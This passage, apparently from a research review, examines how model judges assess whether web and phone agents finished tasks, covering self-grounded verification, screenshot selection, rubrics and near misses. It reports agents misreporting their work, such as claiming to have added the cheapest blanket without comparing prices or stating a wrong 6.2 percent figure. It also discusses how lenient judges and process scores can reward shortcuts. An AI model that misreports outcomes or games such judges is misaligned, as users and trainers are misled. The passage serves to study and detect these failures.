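The judges in these experiments never saw the agent's step-by-step reasoning, so it cannot have caused their agreement bias. They did see the agent's final answer, which was part of the action that ended the attempt, so they could still have deferred to that. A case from VisualWebArena shows that a judge can be lenient without believing the agent.

The user asked the agent to buy the cheapest red blanket in a category. The agent opened the first search result, added it to the cart, and reported that it had added the cheapest one. The judge, using Pan and colleagues' instructions, wrote that this report was misleading because the agent had not compared prices. It still marked the attempt as a success because the agent had put a red blanket in the cart.

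Judge models usually have the knowledge to recognise such failures. When one model was asked in advance how to buy the cheapest deodorant with a certain word on the packaging, it listed sorting by price, checking the packaging and completing the checkout. Yet an ordinary judge had accepted an attempt with no price comparison or checkout. Andrade and colleagues suspect that models fail to use this knowledge because of how they learned it in pretraining, or because later training on human ratings taught them to please people rather than be accurate. They did not test either explanation.

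The bias is also not universal. In the phone study by Wang and colleagues, all six judges based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too strict. Andrade and colleagues did not test any Claude model, but their results show that removing the agent's reasoning is not enough to make a lenient model reliable.

### Writing down the requirements first

Self-grounded verification, the remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose, uses two separate model calls:

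1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, but nothing the agent did. It describes how people typically accomplish such a task.
2. The model receives the task, its own description and the full attempt. It compares them and gives a verdict.

In the deodorant case, the first call produced the list that included price sorting and checkout. The judge can use such a list to identify which steps are missing from the attempt. The results below combine both benchmarks.

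| Judge model | Successes accepted, before → after | Failures detected, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% → 90% | 34% → 51% | 55% → 65% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% | 60% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% | 68% → 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% | 74% → 81% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% | 81% → 86% |

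GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, by 25 points in failure detection and 14 in accuracy. The method also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision from 73 to 80 percent on AgentRewardBench's human-labelled attempts at VisualWebArena tasks.

Writing the description in a separate call matters more than having a description. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47 percent of failures on VisualWebArena without a description and 49 percent when it wrote the description and judged the attempt in a single call. Splitting the same instructions into two calls raised detection to 67 percent, and a dedicated prompt for the first call raised it to 71 percent. When the model could already see the attempt, it tended to write requirements that the attempt met. Rosset and colleagues had the same problem when one call both wrote and scored the criteria for their Universal Verifier, and they also separated the two steps.

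The extra call takes little compute, and a smaller model can write the description nearly as well. The larger drawback is that the judge rejects more real successes. On VisualWebArena, the share of successes that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted fell from 90 to 84 percent. Some of these new rejections are debatable. For example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest item may buy the first search result, which happens to be the cheapest. The programmatic check counts this as a success, but the judge rejects it because the agent never compared prices. The purchase met the user's request, but accepting it in training would reward a shortcut that fails whenever the first result is not the cheapest.

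Many accepted attempts are still failures. The published rates imply that precision with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from about 60 to 72 percent on VisualWebArena and from 43 to 58 percent on OSWorld. If an agent were trained on the accepted OSWorld attempts, about two in five of its training examples would be failures.

Andrade and colleagues also tested whether the better verdicts helped agents complete tasks. On VisualWebArena, the judge reviewed each attempt when the agent tried to stop, and gave written feedback if it classified the task as unfinished. The agent completed 45 percent of tasks without a judge, 46 percent with an ordinary judge and 54 percent with self-grounded verification. Compared with running the agent without a judge, token use was 1.5 times as high with the ordinary judge and 2.2 times as high with self-grounded verification. On OSWorld, where the judge checked progress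 every five steps, the completion rates were 22, 24 and 27 percent, in the same order.

Wrong rejections did little harm in this setting. The two-step judge wrongly rejected finished work in 7.4 percent of the VisualWebArena tasks, but the agent ultimately failed in only 0.8 percent. Pan and colleagues' early tests had suggested the opposite. Here, however, the agent was a much newer model and could continue from where it had stopped.

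In another experiment, the agent wrote a reflection after each attempt, based on the judge's verdict, and read it before trying the task again. After three rounds, the completion rate had risen by up to 21 points with the programmatic check and up to 10.4 points with self-grounded verification, but had improved little with the ordinary judge. The researchers did not update the agent's weights in any of these experiments, so the results do not show what effect self-grounded verification would have as a reward in training.

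### Withholding the final answer

WebJudge leaves out the agent's reasoning and final answer, so it avoids any false claims they contain. This loses little information when the task is to make a purchase or change a setting, because success should leave evidence on the screen.

When the user asks for information, however, the agent's answer is the result to be judged. In one attempt that Rosset and colleagues describe, the user asked about the performance of an image-captioning model. The agent opened the correct research paper, which reported an improvement of 2.8 percent on a standard measure, but told the user 6.2 percent. In another, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. A judge that isn't given the final answer cannot detect either failure, because the agent reached the right page in both cases.

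A compromise is to have the judge consider the agent's reply only when the task requires an answer. Pan and colleagues, in instructions reproduced by Andrade and colleagues, tell the judge to consider the reply for information requests but not for navigation or changes to a page. This may not be enough if the reply remains in the input, since the judge in the blanket case had this instruction and still discussed the reply.

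It is unclear how much withholding the agent's answer from the judge reduces false positives. On CUAVerifierBench, WebJudge, which isn't shown the answer, accepted far fewer failed runs as successes than WebVoyager's judge when both ran on older models, but only slightly fewer when both ran on GPT-5.2. Newer models may be less easily misled by false answers, or other differences between the two judges may have hidden the benefit.

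### Scoring with and without screenshots

The Universal Verifier keeps the agent's text but applies its criteria twice:

1. It scores each criterion from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
2. It scores the criteria again with the relevant screenshots.
3. It examines differences between the two scores as possible signs of invented claims.

In the image-captioning case, the answer looks complete from the text alone because the agent visited the right paper and reported a figure, but the screenshot shows that the figure is wrong. The text-only pass is also useful, because a judge with screenshots can fill in information that the agent left out. If the list of maps is visible on the screen, for example, the judge may credit the agent with delivering it. The text-only pass makes it easier to notice that the user never received the list.

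This approach can handle information requests, but it requires many model calls. Of the 65 calls for the typical 47-screenshot attempt, 47 rate the relevance of the screenshots and 10 examine the selected ones. The text-only pass adds little to that total. Rosset and colleagues' error rates are for the full procedure, so they do not show how much the double scoring contributes to the verifier's strictness or low false positive rate. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the improvement in agreement with human labels to better criteria.

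Double scoring also depends on a model that reads screenshots accurately, which may be one reason the Universal Verifier accepted many more failures with GPT-4o than with GPT-5.2. Andrade and colleagues found that many errors left after self-grounded verification came from poor visual perception. In one case, the agent and the judge both miscounted the objects in a picture, so the judge's own reading of the screen appeared to confirm the wrong answer.

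## Misread and invented screen contents

A judge that ignores the agent's own account still has to get the facts from the screen. It can fail for four reasons: the decisive screen is missing from its input, it overlooks that screen among many others, it misreads the screen, or it assumes something the screen doesn't show. Adding screenshots can supply a missing screen, but it also makes the decisive one easier to overlook and doesn't prevent misreading.

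### Four causes of a wrong reading

The agent that opened the second product in the first row, instead of the second row, passed because the judge never saw the grid. Lù and colleagues use this case to illustrate what can happen when a judge lacks the screenshots. A screenshot can also leave out part of a page. In tests by Xue and colleagues, SeeAct and Agent-E saved images of the full page, while Browser Use, Claude Computer Use and Operator saved only the visible part, so anything further down was missing unless the agent scrolled to it.

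It is unclear how often the lack of full-page images affects a judge's verdict. SeeAct, Agent-E, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.5 had similar success rates, each completing about 30 percent of the tasks. With GPT-4o, WebJudge agreed with human labels on 86.7 and 86.0 percent of attempts by the two agents with full-page images, and on 81.4 and 86.3 percent of attempts by the two without. With o4-mini, agreement was slightly higher for the two agents without full-page images.

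**Overlooked screens.** A user asked a phone agent to create a subfolder in the phone's pictures folder. The agent did so and then moved to another location, so the last screenshot did not show the new subfolder. Wang and colleagues tested five judging methods from earlier work, and at least four marked the attempt as a failure. Only two of the five were limited to the last screenshot, so at least two of the methods that got it wrong had the earlier steps in their input. Wang and colleagues call this error last-frame anchoring. It accounted for 12 of the 30 successful attempts that at least four methods rejected with GPT-5-mini, more than any other error. A judge that makes this error could also accept a failed attempt if the last screen looked right and only an earlier one showed the mistake.

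A judge can mistake failure for success by misreading a single character. When asked for used cars from 2004 to 2012, Operator set the filter to 2001 to 2012, and a judge that misread one digit would accept this. Xue and colleagues found that 57.7 percent of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting. These settings may appear on the screen only as a number in a box or a highlighted option. People misread screens too. AgentRewardBench's experts, for example, accepted a picture of a phone screenshot as a desktop one.

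**Assumed contents.** The annotator who credited an agent with listing services at UPS locations had relied on what such locations usually offer. In a task about weekly house cleaning, the agent selected a weekly filter on one platform but recommended a provider it had found elsewhere. The same annotator, working for Rosset and colleagues, first counted the weekly requirement as met, although nothing showed that this provider offered weekly cleaning. Model judges invent evidence in a similar way. In the classified-advertisement case, the judge wrote that a location appeared on a page the agent had never opened.

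### Screenshots, page text, both or neither

Lù and colleagues tested their GPT-4o mini judge with the final screenshot, with the accessibility tree (a text version of the page), with both, and with neither. The table includes false positive rates calculated from the published figures, assuming the benchmark's overall success rate.

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
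|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 19% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 18% |

The tree made the judge more likely to accept both successful and failed attempts. With the tree, it accepted a slightly larger share of failures than with no view of the page. Adding the tree to the screenshot also lowered precision, and Lù and colleagues concluded that the extra information distracted the judge.

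That conclusion rests on one small model and differences of a few points. The researchers also ran three larger models with either the tree or the screenshot. GPT-4o had higher precision with the tree (69.8 percent) than with the screenshot (68.1 percent), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL had slightly higher precision with the screenshot. All four models, however, accepted more of the real successes when they used the tree, which raised their recall.

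On VisualWebArena, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had higher precision with the screenshot than with the tree (64.8 against 61.0 percent), although screenshots should help most there because many tasks depend on pictures that the tree cannot show. GPT-4o's precision was 60.7 percent with the screenshot and 63.0 percent with the tree, and the other two models were also slightly less precise with the screenshot. The picture that mattered may often have been on an earlier page, which neither version of the judge saw. The models may also have been poor at using the pictures they did see.

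### More screenshots or sharper ones

On phone tasks, Wang and colleagues measured the tradeoff between the number of screenshots they gave their simple judge and the resolution of those screenshots. As they added screenshots, they lowered the resolution to keep the total image input about the same.

| Maximum screenshots | Share of original resolution | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
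|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

Both models did best with a number of screenshots in the middle of the range. With three, the judge probably missed decisive screens, and with up to 192, the images were too small to read reliably.

The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of legibility. Only 12 of the 931 attempts had more than 48 screenshots, so raising the limit to 192 gave the judge almost no new screenshots but far less detail in each one. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points with GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, or about 37 and 31 more wrong verdicts. The accuracy figures don't show how many of these were false positives.

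Text descriptions of the screen helped little. When judges had three screenshots, adding the list of interface elements raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.4.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether evenly spaced screenshots miss brief messages, such as a confirmation that disappears after a few seconds. They compared even spacing with a method that favoured screens around informative actions, such as entering text or switching apps. With a limit of eight screenshots, which forced the judge to skip screens in 61.9 percent of attempts, accuracy was 89.6 percent with even spacing and 89.3 percent with the alternative. Even spacing was right on 30 of the 57 attempts where the two versions disagreed. Choosing screens by action had no clear benefit on these phone tasks. Neither method can recover a message that disappeared before the agent took its next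 screenshot.

### Long attempts

Web agents can produce much longer records. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, often took more than 100 screenshots per task in tests by Xue and colleagues. The researchers compared three judges' verdicts on Operator's attempts with human labels. The figures below are for GPT-4o.

| Judge | Screenshots it reads | Agreement on Operator | Average over all agents tested |
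|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Last one | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| WebVoyager's judge | All | 76.7% | 73.9% |
| WebJudge | Selected for relevance | 81.8% | 83.6% |

Xue and colleagues sorted Operator's attempts by number of steps. As attempts got longer, agreement fell significantly for Pan and colleagues' judge and for WebVoyager's, but WebJudge's agreement stayed relatively high even at 80 steps. The researchers attribute the decline to missing intermediate steps for Pan and colleagues' judge and to too many screenshots for WebVoyager's.

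The averages fit this explanation for the judge that reads only the last screenshot, but less well for WebVoyager's judge. The WebVoyager judge's agreement was higher on Operator than on any of the other four agents it judged, though it should have done badly there if too many screenshots were its main problem.

Agreement may also decline with length because the long attempts probably included more failures, since Operator's failed attempts took nearly twice as many steps as its successful ones. Any lenient judge agrees with people less often when more of the attempts are failures, even if it reads long and short attempts equally well. For example, one that accepts 90 percent of successes and 50 percent of failures agrees with them on 78 percent of attempts if 70 percent succeed, but on only 62 percent if 30 percent succeed.

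In Andrade and colleagues' desktop results, by contrast, long failures were easier to detect than short ones. A long attempt is probably harder to judge when the agent works steadily and makes one small mistake than when it visibly strays from the task.

The model that selects the screenshots can also change the verdict. On AgentRewardBench, Xue and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with their small trained model in WebJudge's screenshot stage, which chooses and describes the screens, and kept the same final judge. Precision rose from 73.7 to 75.7 percent, but recall fell from 71.2 to 58.0 percent, meaning the judge rejected many more real successes.

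### How the Universal Verifier compares claims with screens

WebJudge gives each screenshot one relevance score for the whole task. If there is room for only some of the screenshots, many views of a product search could crowd out the only view of the checkout. The Universal Verifier avoids this by choosing screenshots separately for each of its criteria. Rosset and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

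1. **Score relevance.** A model looks at one screenshot at a time and scores its relevance to every criterion. The results form a table called the relevance matrix, with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion.
2. **Select screenshots.** The verifier keeps the highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion, up to five in the typical configuration. If scores are tied, it prefers the later screenshot. Once a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the verifier can drop earlier ones that score below 5.
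3. **Extract evidence.** A model examines each selected screenshot and records what it shows about the relevant criteria.
4. **Check assumptions.** The verifier compares what the criteria assumed about the website with what the screenshots show, and drops any criterion whose condition did not apply.
5. **Score the attempt.** The verifier compares the agent's claims with the evidence. If they conflict, the screenshot takes precedence.

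In one example, the user asked the agent to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The tenth screenshot scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the purchase, and the last scored the reverse. A judge that read only the last screenshot could not have checked whether either magazine had recommended the product.

The comparison in the last step can have five results, three of which count as failures.

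| Evidence | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: a screenshot conflicts with the claim | The page has a booking calendar, but the agent reports that there is no booking system | Failure |
| Fabrication: the claim has no basis | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot | Failure |
| Omission: the agent did not look at everything it needed | Asked for the top hockey team in a conference, the agent checks only one of its divisions | Failure |
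| Supported inference from absence: nothing on any page suggests that the thing exists | The agent finds no way to book on any page and reports that online booking is unavailable | Success |
| Visual confirmation: the screenshots support a result that the agent did not justify | The agent does not say that the doctors it found are women, but their photos suggest that they are | Success |

The agent's false report of a 6.2 percent gain in the image-captioning case counts as a contradiction. The verifier deducted a point for an even smaller discrepancy in the face-wash attempt, where the agent wrote the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". The UPS services would count as fabrication, no matter how plausible they were.

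These categories limit the judge's assumptions but don't eliminate them. The verifier distinguishes an omission from a supported inference by whether the missing thing is commonly known to exist, so it still relies on general knowledge, which may be wrong about a particular business. Inferring a doctor's gender from a photo can also be wrong.

The earlier steps can also fail. If the relevance model gives the decisive screenshot a low score, the later steps may never receive it. Dropping earlier screenshots saves work but could remove a warning that appeared only once.

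For a typical attempt with 47 screenshots, the Universal Verifier makes 65 model calls, WebJudge makes 49, and WebVoyager's judge makes one. The screenshot calls can run in parallel, and a smaller model can do the relevance scoring, so neither time nor cost has to grow in proportion to the number of calls.

The procedure's results also depend heavily on the model that applies it. Rosset and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the criteria for their internal set and varied only the model that scored the attempts. GPT-4o still accepted 34 percent of the failures as successes, almost as many as when it wrote its own criteria. With GPT-5.2's criteria, o4-mini's rate fell from 15 to 7 percent, and GPT-5.2 itself accepted no failures. Newer models were not always stricter. GPT-5.1 accepted 12 percent and the older GPT-5 only 3 percent, but with about 59 failures, this is a difference of about five attempts.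 The experiment does not separate how well a model reads a screen from how leniently it interprets what it reads.

### Accidental and recurring misreadings

A misreading matters most for training if the judge repeats it whenever the agent reaches a certain kind of page.

Repeated runs suggest that most errors recur from one reading to the next. Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o three times on their internal set. It accepted 45 percent of the failed attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If it had accepted each failed attempt independently with a probability of 45 percent, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. The judge probably accepted mostly the same attempts each time, which would also explain why majority voting helped so little in Andrade and colleagues' experiments.

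The five phone judging methods also made many of the same mistakes. If they had erred independently at their measured rates, at least four of them would have misjudged the same attempt in about three of the 931 cases with GPT-5-mini and about four with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Wang and colleagues found 48 and 78. Of the 18 failures that at least four methods accepted as successes with GPT-5-mini, 17 were also accepted by at least four with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Changing the method or switching between these two models would therefore not remove most of these false positives. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attempts misjudged with both models may be ambiguous.

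An error that the judge repeats on the same attempt may still be caused by something peculiar to one image. It matters more for training whether the judge also makes the error on similar pages, but neither study measured this. The following division is therefore an inference from the individual cases.

Misreading a digit or miscounting objects in a picture is probably a one-time error, because the next page will show a different number or picture. Errors caused by missing screens are more likely to recur. If a shop puts a required option below the visible part of the page, every attempt that does not scroll there will lack the same evidence. A website that marks the selected colour with only a faint outline could also cause repeated errors, especially if the judge receives small images.

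Pages that resemble a successful result probably also cause recurring errors. In one phone task, the user asked for the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London on a certain date. The agent reached a results page with the right route and date but never identified the cheapest flight. The judges accepted the attempt because the page looked right. Wang and colleagues call this error a surface UI match. It accounted for 8 of the 18 shared false positives with GPT-5-mini and 17 of the 71 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Other flight searches lead to pages with the same layout, so a judge could repeat this mistake across many routes and dates.

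Recurring errors can also make a judge too strict. In a music app, an agent added the requested songs to the playing queue from a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result and the judges rejected the attempt. If the app gives no visible confirmation, a judge is likely to reject other successful attempts that end the same way. Training would then favour agents that open the queue before stopping, which adds a step but makes success visible.

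## Wrong items and unfinished steps that look like success

A judge that reads every screen correctly can still accept a failed attempt if it overlooks part of what the user asked for. An attempt that meets most of the instruction but fails a required part is a near miss. Near misses take four main forms.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | The agent picks something other than what the instruction identifies | A used Porsche that is not the cheapest match |
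| Unmet constraint | The price, date, size or sort order is wrong | A filter for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the user asked for 2004 to 2012 |
| Missing last action | The agent prepares the task but omits the step that completes it | Cereal in the cart, but no order |
| Undelivered information | The agent finds the answer but does not give it to the user | A list of maps that never reaches the user |

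The forms overlap. A car that is not the cheapest is the wrong item, but it also breaks a constraint on price.

### Three near misses

In the cereal attempt, the agent told the user only that it had found the cheapest cereal. The judge itself introduced the false claim that the agent had purchased it. Lù and colleagues classify the error as a missed detail of the instruction.

The Porsche attempt failed at a different point. To find the cheapest suitable 911, the agent correctly limited the results to certified cars from 2019 or later within 200 miles and sorted them by price, lowest first. But it then chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the same results.

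In the third case, the user wanted a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps. The agent reached the right page on the website of the MTA, New York's transit authority, and extracted the names of the maps, but it ended the attempt without including them in its answer. An annotator who labelled this attempt and the Porsche one for Rosset and colleagues was at first inclined to give both too much credit.

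Lù and colleagues describe a similar failure. A user asked for the shortest driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The agent did everything needed to find the time but then reported that the task was unfeasible. The judge correctly noted that the travel time was on the screen but did not object to the agent's report. Anyone who reads the whole record sees the answer and can easily forget that the user received only the final message.

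### How often agents fail this way

Xue and colleagues classified 57.7 percent of Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web as filter and sorting errors and 19.6 percent as navigation errors. The remaining 22.7 percent included misunderstood tasks, rare errors and incomplete steps, such as filling in a form without clicking "Submit". Operator often overlooked limits on numbers and dates, even though it routinely rechecked the requirements and corrected its own filters.

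These are shares of the agent's failures, not of the judge's errors. They suggest that a judge will evaluate many near misses, but they don't measure how many it will mark as successes.

Rosset and colleagues used their Universal Verifier to count errors in attempts by two agents, Fara-7B and a stronger GPT-5 agent. On Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B averaged 0.72 selection errors per attempt, which include wrong items and unmet constraints, and the GPT-5 agent averaged 0.33. On WebTailBench, the GPT-5 agent again made fewer selection errors (0.49 against 0.79 per attempt) but slightly more execution and strategy errors (1.05 against 0.99). Execution and strategy errors include skipped steps and undelivered answers, but also miscounting and blocked pages. The counts come from a model judge, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that a more capable agent may choose the right item more often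 without becoming better at finishing the task.

### Why a tidy workflow is persuasive

Good steps are evidence of success. An agent that sets the right filters is more likely to choose the right car than one that ignores them, so a judge that gives credit for filters will often be right. But the agent can still choose the wrong car, and screenshots of the correct filters won't show that mistake.

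In the Porsche attempt, anyone checking the filters would have seen that the agent had met several requirements. They would have noticed the failure only by comparing the chosen car with the others in the list. The annotator who first accepted the attempt later concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step." The maps attempt also looked convincing, because the agent had found the right page and information.

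Rules about filters can even make this error more likely. Xue and colleagues instruct WebJudge to check that the agent used the site's sort function when the task includes words such as "cheapest", and that any filter exactly matches the range in the task. The settings in the Porsche attempt appear to satisfy both rules. WebJudge also doesn't read the agent's final answer, so it could miss the wrong choice unless the actions or screenshots showed which car the agent had picked.

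### Recognising that an agent stopped early

Premature termination is when an agent stops before completing the task. Signs in the record can include a last screenshot that still shows an unused "Submit" or "Place order" button, a list of actions with no click on that button, and the absence of a later page confirming the order or booking. The agent's closing message may also describe only preparation, as in the cereal attempt.

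Most of these signs are things missing from the record. A judge that looks for progress finds it in almost every step of the cereal attempt, since the agent opened the category, identified the product and added it to the cart. Nothing on these pages rules out a purchase, so the judge has to detect that the record shows no order.

An agent's decision to stop can look like a sign of success. Rosset and colleagues divided the AgentRewardBench attempts into 595 that the agent ended itself and 707 that ran out of steps. Experts had marked 52 percent of the first group (312) as successes, but only 6 percent of the second (44). Stopping therefore gives a judge some evidence of success, but the first group also contained 283 failures, 30 percent of all the failures in the benchmark. Some of these agents may have finished with a wrong answer rather than stopped too early.

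Results from OSWorld-Pro suggest that models identify what an agent is working on more easily than whether it has finished. Wang and colleagues used model judges to label which subgoal each step of a desktop task served and whether the step completed it. They scored the answers with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.0 on identifying the subgoal and 94.3 on completion. With reasoning switched off, those scores fell to 94.5 and 67.8. Two smaller models from the same family also lost more on completion than on identifying the subgoal, though the difference was smaller. The scores do not show whether the extra errors were mostly false completions.

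Sometimes an agent is right to stop before the last action. Rosset and colleagues use "critical point" for the boundary of a transaction, such as a payment, that the agent should not cross without the user's permission. Stopping there is a success if the agent lacks permission to continue and a failure if it has permission.

The instruction's wording may not settle which rule applies. In both the face-wash and cereal tasks, the user told the agent to buy the product. The Universal Verifier's criteria for the face-wash task, set on Amazon, required the agent to proceed only up to the critical point, while the experts in the cereal task expected an order. Stopping before placing the order can therefore be a success on a live shop and a failure on a simulated one. The trainer needs to give the judge the chosen rule, or the judge may accept every full cart as the finished work of a cautious agent.

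### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric divides the task into criteria, each worth a maximum number of points. The judge must then consider each requirement separately, which makes it less likely to overlook a missing step when several others are correct. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria, with guidance on partial credit for each, before it reads the attempt, and a second model call checks whether the criteria depend on one another. It then scores each criterion and calculates a process score from the points. A separate call decides whether the attempt achieved the user's goal.

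A conditional criterion applies only in certain circumstances. When a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable, the criterion for ordinary blueberries should count only if the shop has no organic ones. That information isn't available when the model writes the rubric, so the verifier decides whether the criterion applies after examining the screenshots.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

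$$r_{\text{proc}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}} e_i}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}} m_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of criteria that apply, $e_i$ is the points the agent earned on criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is the maximum. The score runs from 0 to 1, and Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 or more as a process success. The outcome is a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The two verdicts can also differ when a website blocks a careful agent.

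In one example, the user asked how much it cost to select a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates. If there were no such flights, the agent was to say so.

| Criterion | Points earned | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Run the specified search on AirAsia's site | 2 | 2 |
| Determine whether direct flights exist in both directions | 7 | 7 |
| Report the cost of a window seat (only if direct flights exist) | 1 | 4 |
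| Total | 10 | 13 |

Direct flights existed, so all three criteria applied and the process score was 10/13, or 0.77. But the user had asked for a price, and the agent earned only one of the four points for reporting it. The outcome should therefore be a failure by the reasonable-user standard.

The score was just below the threshold for a process success. One more point for a partly correct price would have raised it to 11/13, or 0.85, and the attempt would have passed on process even though the user still lacked the right price. If there had been no direct flights, the third criterion would not have counted, and the same work on the first two would have earned 9/9.

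The score was high because nine of the 13 points were for preparation, which the agent did perfectly. If a trainer used the process score alone as the reward, an agent could earn most of the reward without answering the question.

An agent can also complete most of the subgoals it works on and still leave many tasks unfinished. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1 percent of the feasible subgoals it worked on, but it completed every feasible subgoal in only 74.8 percent of tasks. Wang and colleagues selected GPT-5.6 Sol itself as the model judge for these results.

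### Do ordinary judges reward good process?

Rosset and colleagues compared the success rates reported by each benchmark's own judge with the Universal Verifier's process and outcome scores. These two scores offer a way to test whether judges mistake good work for a finished task.

| Benchmark and agent | Benchmark's own judge | Process success | Outcome success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
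| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

In all six rows, the success rate given by the benchmark's judge is closer to the process rate than to the outcome rate. On WebTailBench, at least 23.6 percent of the GPT-5 agent's attempts must have passed on process and failed on outcome, although blocked websites account for some of these.

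This fits the idea that ordinary judges reward a good workflow, but a simpler explanation is that process success is the more generous standard, so any lenient judge will tend to match it more closely.

Comparisons with human labels are also mixed. On the external set of CUAVerifierBench, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o agreed better with people's process labels than with their outcome labels (kappa of 0.22 against 0.13). On the internal set, it agreed better with the outcome labels (0.31 against 0.17). WebJudge with o4-mini showed the same reversal. These figures do not establish that judges generally grade the process instead of the result, although the individual cases are convincing.

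People also agree less about process than about outcome. Before seeing the verifier's verdict, two annotators gave the same yes-or-no process label to 72.8 percent of the external attempts and the same outcome label to 79.6 percent. Their process scores differed by 0.21 on average, enough to move the AirAsia attempt from 0.77 to nearly full marks.

### Faults in the rubric itself

A model writing a rubric can add criteria that the user never asked for, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and songs by the performers from Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The attempt earned 5 of 9 points, or 0.56, and failed. Without the three invented criteria, it earned 5 of 6 points, or 0.83, and passed. The verifier now instructs the model to include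 only what the task requires.

Removing invented criteria does not explain every improvement. Another task asked for the coffee shop closest to the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta. The attempt scored 2 of 8 points under the old rubric and 9 of 9 under the new one. Rosset and colleagues count 4 points lost to invented criteria, but removing those criteria would only have raised the score to 2 of 4. The new rubric also awarded points for finding the hotel, whereas the old one had required the agent to report the hotel's details.

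A rubric can also test the wrong thing. For a question about how many people work remotely, a criterion might require the number of remote job postings. An agent that reported the postings would earn full points for a wrong answer. Rosset and colleagues had an automated research agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, revise the verifier's instructions. The research agent found that such substitutions caused false positives and added a rule against them.

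A judge can also wrongly penalize the same error more than once. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, the user wanted the net worth of the NSYNC or Backstreet Boys member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. The agent lost points for identifying the wrong person, but not on the next criterion, which asked for the net worth of the person it had identified. Their verifier judges each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably given what it knew at that step.

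This rule gives a fairer account of where the agent went wrong, but it also raises the process score of an attempt whose final answer is useless. Trainers who use it therefore need the separate outcome verdict even more.

Finally, a rubric can leave out a requirement. If a model writes the rubric for the cereal task after seeing the agent's attempt, it might award points for finding the cereal and adding it to the cart, but none for placing the order. Writing the rubric before seeing the attempt makes this less likely, but the model may still miss a requirement.

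### Which constraints a user would waive

Even with a complete rubric, someone must decide how strictly to apply each requirement. Rosset and colleagues judge the outcome by the user's primary intent. They assume that an OpenTable booking is acceptable when the user asks to book a table through Resy, unless the user has ruled it out. They also assume that most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying an unrequested warranty.

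Xue and colleagues are stricter about filters. In WebJudge's instructions for Online-Mind2Web, they count a filter from $0 to $200 as a failure if the user asked for items between $25 and $200, and a filter for two or more bedrooms as a failure if the user asked for exactly two. This is reasonable if the user wants to see the filtered list, because the list contains items that don't belong there. But if the user wants one item and the agent picks a suitable one for $60, the wrong filter has done no harm.

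The instructions contain two exceptions. An agent doesn't need to filter if the page already shows every available item, and an empty list of results can still be a success if the agent searched correctly. A general-purpose version of the instructions omits both.

In training, the stricter rule may make sense even when the chosen item is acceptable. The agent may need the exact filter next time, and rewarding a loose one could teach it to rely on luck. But the rule then rewards a preferred method as well as the result, so the judge will reject agents that reached the same result in another valid way.

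Strict judging can exclude many successes. Experts judged that the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent completed 55.1 percent of its WebArena tasks, while WebJudge with o4-mini marked 33.3 percent as completed. The filter rules alone cannot explain the gap, because WebJudge with GPT-4o marked 52.6 percent as completed.

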